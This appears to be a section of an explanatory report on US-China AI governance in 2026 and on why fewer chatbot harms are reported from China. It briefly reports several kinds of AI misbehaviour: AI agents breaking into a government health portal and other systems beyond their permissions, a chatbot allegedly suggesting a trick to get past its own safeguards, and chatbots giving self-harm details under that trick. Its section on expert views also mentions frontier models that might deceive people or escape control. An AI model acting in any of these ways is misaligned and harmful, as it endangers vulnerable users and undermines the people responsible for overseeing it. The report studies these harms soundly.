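The channel is meant to stop serious incidents from escalating. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV he understood the channel was already operating. But in November, news agencies still described it as an idea the presidents hoped to bring closer to completion.

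The agent break-ins of 2026 gave the two governments an obvious use for the channel. OpenAI had already apologised to Australia because one of its agents entered a government health data portal in June. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it was unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

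If agents from a Chinese laboratory entered the control network of an American port during a test, and the port's engineers traced the traffic to China, Washington would have to decide whether it was sabotage. If an American official called Beijing, the Chinese official who answered would have to find the company, which would then have to search its own records. The Chinese official might have nothing useful to say for days, since OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find evidence against its own agents.

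Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said such a system would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. He argued to Lim and Kok that the two countries need not trust each other first, as long as they recognise that both are vulnerable. That is a good argument for starting with a hotline. But Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that the proposal gives no role to companies, which would be the first to know what their agents had done. China's reporting duties are broader than those in the American state laws, so if Chinese companies comply, a Chinese official might have better information than an American one.

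### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what he wanted from the next summit. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. He was asking for more than his own government required, since such testing was still voluntary in the United States.

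Trump, joined by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. China also announced that both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI. The White House had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared on 20 November.

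Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have limits on AI, "at least" minimal ones. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). On 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News he would accept reasonable rules unless they destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*).

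Bessent made the most specific claim the same day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The claim fits both Xi's general position and what the two governments said in Lima. The Global Times report of China's account does not mention military AI, so it neither confirms nor denies the claim. The evidence is weaker than for the nuclear promise, which both sides put in writing.

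Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. "Any" military decision would include a drone choosing a target. But he then summarised the agreement as meaning that no "major military operation" should start without a human, which would allow a drone to choose targets once a commander had approved the operation. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, so his department would have a strong reason to prefer the narrower reading.

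Human involvement does not guarantee a sound decision either. According to CCTV, CNN reported in September that the American military had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Humans took part at every stage, but the analyst who wrote the report with a chatbot's help had believed its mistaken identification of the cargo. An officer discovered the error before the boarding.

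The two governments had therefore established little by 20 November. Both said that AI should stay under human control and that they would keep talking. The military rule depended on Bessent's word, and the reports from Shenzhen do not describe a separate session of the dialogue that the September texts had scheduled for November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

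### How the experts understand "AI safety"

Researchers, company staff and former officials from both countries kept holding unofficial meetings, which diplomats call Track II, while the governments were barely talking. A participant in some of these meetings wrote in Geopolitechs in May 2026 that the two sides meant very different things by "AI safety".

The Chinese participants talked mostly about existing problems, including American chip restrictions, model filing, content rules, AI companions and copyright in training data. Many thought China already had a fairly complete regulatory system and asked why a country without a basic federal AI law should lead the discussion. Some added that if Americans feared frontier AI so much, they should regulate their own companies first.

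The American participants talked mostly about frontier models that might deceive people, obtain resources on their own or escape control. They thought governments needed early warnings and incident reports before a catastrophe, because its effects would cross borders. They also rejected the claim that the United States had no AI rules, citing California's SB 53 and the FTC's consumer protection powers. Some suggested starting with shared methods for testing biological risks or managing agents' permissions. A few wanted both countries to build a shutdown switch into frontier systems.

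This is one person's recollection. The author does not name the other participants, count the meetings or say who chose the guests, and summarises dozens of opinions as two national positions. The account is good evidence that experts on each side made these arguments, and it fits the official complaints in Geneva, but it cannot show how common the views are in either country. It predates the summer's break-ins and version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, both of which gave Chinese experts more reason to discuss loss of control.

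An earlier paper, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. It found people on both sides who worried about AI escaping human control and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This differs from the Geopolitechs account but doesn't contradict it, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements about extreme risks, whereas the Geopolitechs author heard what a mixed group chose to bring up.

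For *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues looked for common ground in more than 40 government policies and company governance documents from the two countries, which they read in the original languages. They sorted the contents using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, then compared the risks described and the remedies proposed. They found strong or moderate overlap on algorithmic transparency, system reliability, consulting many kinds of stakeholders, and using AI to improve safety.

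These topics would make for a calm first meeting, but overlap on paper doesn't show much agreement. Two governments can both call for transparency when one wants a company to open its algorithm to the regulator and the other wants it to publish a safety plan. The study also predicted little of the official agenda. By November 2026 the presidents had discussed hotlines, military decisions and hackers, which became urgent because of new models and break-ins. The overlap may be more useful to the technical staff who work out the details, since a shared interest in reliability could lead to shared tests.

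### What stands in the way

Chinese analysts most often cite distrust, because the government that proposes safety cooperation also restricts China's access to chips. For example, on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Bessent's department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who leads the AI talks, thus also helped tighten the restriction that China objects to most.

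In *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan (2026), who directs a technology and cybersecurity institute at a Chinese state think tank, wrote that responsible countries should not use core technology as a bargaining chip or stretch the definition of national security to cut AI supply chains. But she also supported incident notification and agreed limits on high-risk behaviour. Sun had suggested in May that the two governments discuss chips in separate meetings. The chip dispute did not stop the two governments from talking, so it probably limits how much they can agree on more than whether they meet.

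Bessent defends the restrictions as a safety measure, saying that American laboratories must stay ahead because their models are the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese ones. Frudd also quotes him as saying that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. That is wrong, because American companies' agents carried out the best-documented break-ins of the year.

Some Chinese experts also fear that American testers would use joint testing to gather intelligence, because a thorough check requires access to a model's training data, weights and code. Tests that only put questions to a finished model reveal less, but they can't prove that a government has kept a promise. The fear applies least to models whose weights are already public, which American officials have tested without asking permission. Bessent's proposal to exchange testing methods would avoid the problem because neither side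 would have to hand over a model.

China also prefers to discuss AI at the United Nations, where it presents itself as a voice for developing countries. Some analysts told Geopolitechs that an arrangement between only China and the United States could damage that position. Li's article mentions a UN resolution that China promoted, a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization and a fund for developing countries. China has still joined bilateral talks, though its preference for the UN may make it reluctant to negotiate detailed rules in them.

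Chinese observers also doubt that American promises will last. Congress or a later president could abandon an agreement, or cite China's disclosures under it as proof of bad behaviour. They have reason to doubt, because the dialogue lapsed after one session and Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI. The Democrats' midterm victories added to the uncertainty.

On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train on the output of American models, a practice known as distillation, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe it will hesitate to show their Chinese counterparts how American models work, even for safety. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expected the two governments to leave distillation for later meetings, after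 they had built some trust.

Verification is at least as hard for Washington as for Beijing. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether a person or a program approved a strike. Lim and Kok also recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A new hotline for AI incidents would have the same problem if nobody in Beijing had permission to answer it.

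## Why fewer AI harms are reported from China

The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine became international news after their parents sued. No comparable case has become public in China, where Doubao alone has more than 300 million monthly users. There are five plausible explanations that researchers can test.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Chinese chatbots cause less harm | They do better than American ones in the same tests, and they injure few users abroad |
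| Censors hide the harm | Posts and judgments disappear, and some cases surface outside China |
| Complaints go to hotlines, mediators and regulators | Complaint totals are large while court cases are few |
| Suing pays less | Awards are small, and lawyers do not look for clients |
| People worry about other risks | Surveys show less concern about AI, and other disputes get the attention |

More than one explanation can be true. The best supported is that suing pays less in China than in the United States. There is fairly good evidence that complaints go through channels the public cannot see, but only weak evidence that Chinese chatbots are safer. Chinese court records have certainly become harder to find, but nobody appears to have measured how much news of AI harm the censors remove.

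### Tests of chatbots with users in crisis

After Raine's parents sued, Alex Colville tested DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 for the China Media Project. He asked each chatbot eleven questions in Chinese and in English. The questions began innocently, grew more worrying, and included a trick that ChatGPT had allegedly suggested to Raine for getting past safeguards. All three chatbots urged Colville to talk to a professional or someone he trusted, and listed emergency hotlines. The trick failed in Chinese, but in English DeepSeek and Ernie gave detailed information that could have helped someone end their life, followed by a warning.

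The test was small, with 33 questions in each language and one person judging the answers. Colville did not put the questions to ChatGPT. He compared the Chinese chatbots' answers with passages that the Raines' lawyers had chosen from months of conversation with ChatGPT. He nevertheless wrote in *Secure Engagements* that the Chinese chatbots "consistently outperform ChatGPT" in a crisis, which his test could not show.

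Thorbecke, in *The AI suicide problem knows no borders*, described a similar attempt on DeepSeek. The chatbot kept urging her to call a hotline and reminded her that it was an AI. She called the experiment "purely anecdotal" and noted that Raine's months of use might have weakened ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which a single-session test cannot detect.

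Even if the Chinese chatbots handle crises better, the state's filing tests are probably not the reason. Colville looked through the sample questions that accompany the filing standard. Those on physical and mental health dealt mostly with health disinformation, and none mentioned suicide.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, peer-reviewed test in *Between Help and Harm*. They took 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets and sent almost all of them to five models, three times each. Another program scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following a protocol that psychologists and people with lived experience helped write.

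| Model | Developer | Average score | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, messages about self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | OpenAI | 4.94 | 0.26% | No more than 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| gpt-4o-mini | OpenAI | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

DeepSeek gave about 31 harmful replies out of 6,132, compared with about 29 for gpt-4o-mini and 16 for gpt-5-nano. Grok did far worse. The American models differed from one another much more than DeepSeek differed from OpenAI's, so country of origin predicts little here. The figures for self-harm are more useful than the overall rates, which are lowered by the three-fifths of messages that did not describe a crisis.

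GPT-4o-mini is a smaller relative of GPT-4o, the model in the first OpenAI lawsuits. The smaller model's average score was low mainly because it often gave the same stock reply. The researchers found DeepSeek's replies formal and emotionally muted. A colder chatbot might also make users less dependent on it, but the researchers did not test that.

The study has two important limits. The models received single messages with no earlier conversation, so the results cannot show how a companion behaves after six months. Also, gpt-4o-mini itself scored the replies. Its scores came within one point of the human experts' scores 84% of the time, while the experts came within one point of each other 95% of the time.

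*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a preprint, reports how often models directly answered 30 questions related to suicide. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did so 19% and 27% of the time, compared with 22% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-5 models did so more often than all three. A direct answer is not always harmful, since clinicians had rated some of the questions as riskier than others.

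Medical advice is a fairer comparison with the Wan family's suit over epilepsy medicine. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* tested Chinese and American chatbots on 42 patient questions about diabetic kidney disease. ChatGPT gave three unsafe answers, DeepSeek four, Kimi and Qwen five each, Gemini six and Doubao seven. The differences were not statistically significant, but a study of 42 questions could have detected only a large difference.

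Chinese products also have users abroad, where Chinese censorship and courts do not affect whether harms are reported. Americans can use DeepSeek and the companion app Talkie, yet none of the best-known American lawsuits over users' deaths is against a Chinese company. This is slight evidence that the Chinese products do less harm. But far fewer Americans use them than use ChatGPT, and a family's lawyer would rather sue a company with offices in California.

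These tests suggest that the leading Chinese models are about as safe as the leading American ones in short exchanges. Their safety in such exchanges therefore cannot explain why the United States has dozens of lawsuits over deaths while China has none that are publicly known.

### Missing judgments and deleted posts

In 2014 the Supreme People's Court began requiring courts to upload their judgments to a public website, China Judgments Online. The site held more than 166 million judgments by July 2026. Courts have never uploaded all of their judgments, and they do not systematically publish how many cases they hear, so researchers have had no easy way to tell what is missing.

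*Missing Cases in China's Courts* (Wu and Yang, 2026) describes a way to estimate the total number of cases, including those with no published judgment. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order, so the highest number on a published judgment gives a clue to the total. Statisticians used the same idea in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If a researcher finds k judgments with a highest case number of m, the best estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1.

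Suppose a researcher finds 40 judgments from one division and the highest case number is 980. The estimated total is 980 + 24.5 − 1, or about 1,004 cases, of which the court has published about 4%. When researchers checked such estimates against 110 known totals, the typical error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones.

By this estimate, Chinese courts published about 68% of criminal judgments, 57% of administrative judgments and 40% of civil judgments from 2013 to 2018. A family's claim against a chatbot company would be a civil case. The civil figure is low partly because courts withhold many family disputes and mediated settlements to protect privacy.

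Courts then published a smaller share of their judgments. They uploaded 19.2 million in 2020, 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.1 million in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top court pledges more transparency*. They posted about 76% of criminal judgments in 2018 and 8% in 2022, according to a calculation in another article from the newspaper.

Courts also removed judgments they had already published. Liebman, Stern and colleagues studied these deletions in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (2023), using their own copy of the 42 million cases made public between January 2014 and September 2018. Wu and Yang, whose project includes several of the same researchers, report that more than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared in 2020 and 2021. The deletions seemed fairly haphazard, and politics explained only some of them.

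The Supreme People's Court has defended publishing fewer judgments by arguing, in a statement that Pekingnology translated, that commercial companies run the main databases in many countries. This is true of the United States, but those companies copy records that the public can already see. The Chinese court has meanwhile built a complete database of judgments that only court staff can use. Its new public database is a small selection, with 5,216 reference cases in December 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor.

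Uploads have partly recovered. A court official said that newly published judgments from full hearings rose 99.8% in 2024, Global Times reported. Even if total uploads had also doubled from their 2023 level, they would have reached only about half the 2020 figure. In January 2026 the authorities told courts to stop removing judges' names from online rulings, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026).

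The decline began in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so officials did not start it to hide AI harms. But because of the decline, finding no judgment on the website about a chatbot and a suicide is weak evidence that no such judgment exists.

The evidence on censorship of news and social media is less direct. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), tested what DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen say about subjects the Chinese authorities consider sensitive. The results concern political censorship inside chatbots and do not show whether platforms delete posts about harm from AI, such as a mother's post about a chatbot and her son.

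The most relevant research is a 2013 study in which the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts compared posts on nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before and after censorship. They found that censors often left up criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act. If that still holds, one family's accusation against a company could stay online, but censors would probably remove posts by bereaved parents planning to meet outside the company's offices.

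Chinese censors do not suppress every story about harm from an AI product. Newspapers have published critical tests of companion apps, and the deaths in the Xiaomi SU7 set off a national debate. If censors were hiding many chatbot deaths, some cases would probably have surfaced in Chinese-language media abroad, as other censored stories do. But a case can surface only if somebody connects the death to a chatbot, and parents who never open their child's chat logs may not know that one was involved. Thorbecke thought it "just as likely" that such cases happen and never come to light, and nobody has data that could refute her.

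### Complaints that never become lawsuits

China's complaint system received 19.5 million reports in August 2025 alone. In the first phase of its 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. Both totals fit the prediction that grievances go to companies and regulators, but they don't measure how many people were hurt.

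Mediation also settles disputes before a judge rules on them. The Supreme People's Court reported that mediators settled about 12 million disputes in 2023 before the courts had formally accepted them, roughly 40% of all civil and administrative disputes brought to court. The court does not say how many concerned AI.

American companies also settle in private, as Character.AI did with Garcia, but her complaint is still on file and anyone can read it. A Chinese company that settles before the court accepts the case leaves no public document. Chinese companies therefore have more to gain from settling early, since they can keep the dispute almost entirely private.

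This explanation accounts well for the lack of lawsuits, but it cannot show that the complaints involve serious injuries. The public complaints about companion apps in July 2026 were mostly about money and lost characters. The CAC's AI reporting channel has a category for violations of minors' rights, and companion services must now tell provincial offices how they handle users in crisis. If the CAC published yearly totals from these two sources, outsiders could see whether serious injuries are rare or just hidden from the public.

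### What a lawsuit is worth

Contrary to a common idea, Chinese people do not appear to avoid courts. Chinese courts accepted 37.5 million cases in 2025, nearly 11% more than the year before, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report for 2025. Dismissed workers also go to arbitration readily, because the law sets a clear sum and the process costs them little. A family that blames a chatbot for a death has much less to gain from bringing a case.

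Chinese courts calculate compensation for a death mainly as 20 years of average urban income where the court sits. At the 2024 national average of about 54,000 yuan, that comes to 1.08 million yuan, or about $160,000. Courts usually add a smaller sum for funeral costs and distress. Consumer law also allows punitive damages of up to twice the loss if the company knew its service was defective. The family would have to prove this without discovery.

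Chinese lawyers can work for a share of the award, but since 2021 that share has been capped at 18% of the first million yuan and 15% of the next four million. For the family above, the fee would be at most 192,000 yuan, about $28,000, and the lawyer would get nothing if the family lost. The rules also forbid such fees in group litigation, so a lawyer cannot make up for small awards by representing 50 families in one suit on the same terms.

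An American lawyer might take a third of the award. In the Tesla case, a jury awarded $19.5 million to the estate of Naibel Benavides Leon, and a third of that would be $6.5 million. Such verdicts are rare, and Tesla has appealed that one. But even a one-in-twenty chance of $6.5 million is worth $325,000 on average, more than eleven times what the Chinese lawyer could earn from a guaranteed win. The American lawyer also has higher costs, including expert witnesses and years of discovery.

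American firms therefore look for clients. Edelson, which represents the Raines, advertises that its AI cases have put "billions of dollars at stake" and that it represents more families in AI harm cases than any other firm worldwide. It also mentions a $1.5 billion settlement in a copyright class action against an AI company. These are the firm's own claims, but they explain why a grieving American parent may see an advertisement for a lawyer who handles chatbot deaths.

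The Chinese chatbot judgments so far give people little encouragement to sue. Li won an apology from Baidu but no damages, and Liang lost. The top court has also signalled caution about awarding damages. Its president told the legislature in March 2026 that courts had respected a "margin for error" in innovation (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). The court's September Opinions then made ordinary fault liability the rule and excluded chatbots from product liability.

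This explanation has the strongest evidence of the five, because the rules on fees and damages are public and predate chatbots. They would discourage most families from suing even without censorship.

### What people say they worry about

Surveys show that Chinese respondents are more positive about AI than Americans. In a 2024 survey in 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. A 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but Pew did not ask that question in China.

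The Ipsos question reveals little about attitudes to chatbot deaths because it covered AI products in general, which for many people means translation apps and online shopping. Somebody can think AI does more good than harm and still be furious that a chatbot encouraged a child to hurt himself. Ipsos also surveyed people online, and it warns that its Chinese sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the population. These respondents probably gain more from AI than a retired farmer does.

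Chinese respondents may also hide their real views in surveys. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured this in a 2024 study of support for the Communist Party. More than 90% of people expressed support when asked directly. Support fell to between 50% and 70% in a list experiment, in which each person says only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones.

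Self-censorship probably affects answers about AI less than answers about the Party, since saying you dislike a chatbot is much safer than saying you oppose the Party. But the government promotes AI as a national priority, and some respondents will think they know which answer it wants. Self-censorship still cannot explain all of a gap of 44 percentage points.

A lack of concern in China could be a result of the missing reports as much as a reason for them. Americans have read about the deaths of Raine and Setzer for two years, while most Chinese readers have seen only a few foreign cases. If Chinese newspapers had reported ten such deaths at home, the Ipsos figures might look different.

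Chinese officials wrote binding rules on AI companions when almost no injuries had become public in China. This also counts against the explanation that the government does not care about such harm. Officials give more attention to political content and social stability, but they have not ignored users who become dependent on chatbots.

### Twelve suits beside sixty cases

The law firm Chang Tsi & Partners counted "more than sixty" AI-related cases that had become public in China by August 2026. The coordinated proceeding against OpenAI in San Francisco began with twelve suits in February 2026. At least one more followed in May, when Paul Hebert, founder of the support group AI Recovery Collective, filed a related suit (Tech Observer (2026)).

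The counts of sixty cases in China and twelve in the United States can't show which country has more AI harm, because they cover different things. The Chinese count includes copyright, data rights, personality rights and criminal prosecutions, and it covers every AI company over several years. The American count covers one company and one type of injury in one state's courts. If the Chinese lawyers had counted only suits over a user's suicide, their total might have been zero, and that would not measure harm either.

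Chinese courts have heard more AI disputes than the sixty the law firm counted. *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026) reports that courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025 alone. China Daily's *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* describes rapid growth in the number of such cases in Beijing. The law firm counted only publicly reported cases, usually ones that a court, a journalist or a party chose to publicise.

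Even if AI products caused the same injuries in both countries, far fewer cases could become public in China. Suppose 100 families in each country go to court. In the United States, all 100 complaints normally become public when filed. In China, mediation might settle 40 of the disputes first. If courts then published 40% of the remaining 60 judgments, as they did for civil cases before 2019, the public could find 24. If small awards had also kept three-quarters of the Chinese families from suing, the public could find only six.

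So equal harm could produce 100 public cases in one country and six in the other, even without news censorship. The percentages for AI cases are unknown, and a dispute about a child's death might be more or less likely to settle than an ordinary one, but any reasonable figures would give a large gap. The number of public cases would be a poor measure of harm even if lawyers in both countries counted cases the same way.

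### What American lawsuits overstate

The American count, by contrast, can overstate the number of events, because one event can produce several suits. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, led to seven suits against OpenAI on one day in April 2026. The Soelberg murder-suicide in Connecticut led to two suits, and a judge let the second proceed alongside the first, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

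OpenAI faced 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Eight were overlapping suits by state attorneys general. Together with Florida's suit, they put many of the same claims before nine state courts. A ninth complaint was a proposed class action about children's data. The count of 13 is accurate, but it is almost useless for estimating how many people ChatGPT hurt that week.

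American courts also hear suits over harm that happened elsewhere, as in the Tumbler Ridge and Habib cases. The number of American suits therefore depends on where the company is based as well as where people are harmed.

Lawyers also prefer cases they can explain to a jury. A teenager's death is much easier to present than bad tax advice given to a pensioner, or a student who slowly stops thinking for himself. Somebody who ran an open-weight model at home and became dependent on it may have nobody to sue. These less visible harms might affect more people than the ones in the San Francisco cases, but they would hardly appear in American court records.

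A complaint also gives only one side's account. The newer Tumbler Ridge suits allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended reporting the shooter's account to the authorities and that public relations officials, including Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, overruled the team. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Readers learned of a serious accusation about how a laboratory makes safety decisions, but not whether it is true. They could hardly have learned of a similar accusation against a Chinese laboratory.

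Musk v. OpenAI is a better test of what American litigation can reveal about a laboratory, because the plaintiff was rich enough not to need a settlement. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its non-profit mission. In October 2025 his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, under oath, and the transcript became public. Sutskever described a 52-page memo to board members in which he accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. He also said that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic after dismissing Altman in 2023.

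The public learned all this about two years after the events, and only because of a dispute between two billionaires. The testimony concerned who controlled OpenAI and whether its directors trusted Altman. It included much less about OpenAI's test results or how many users the company had flagged for self-harm, because Musk's claims were about the mission and the money.
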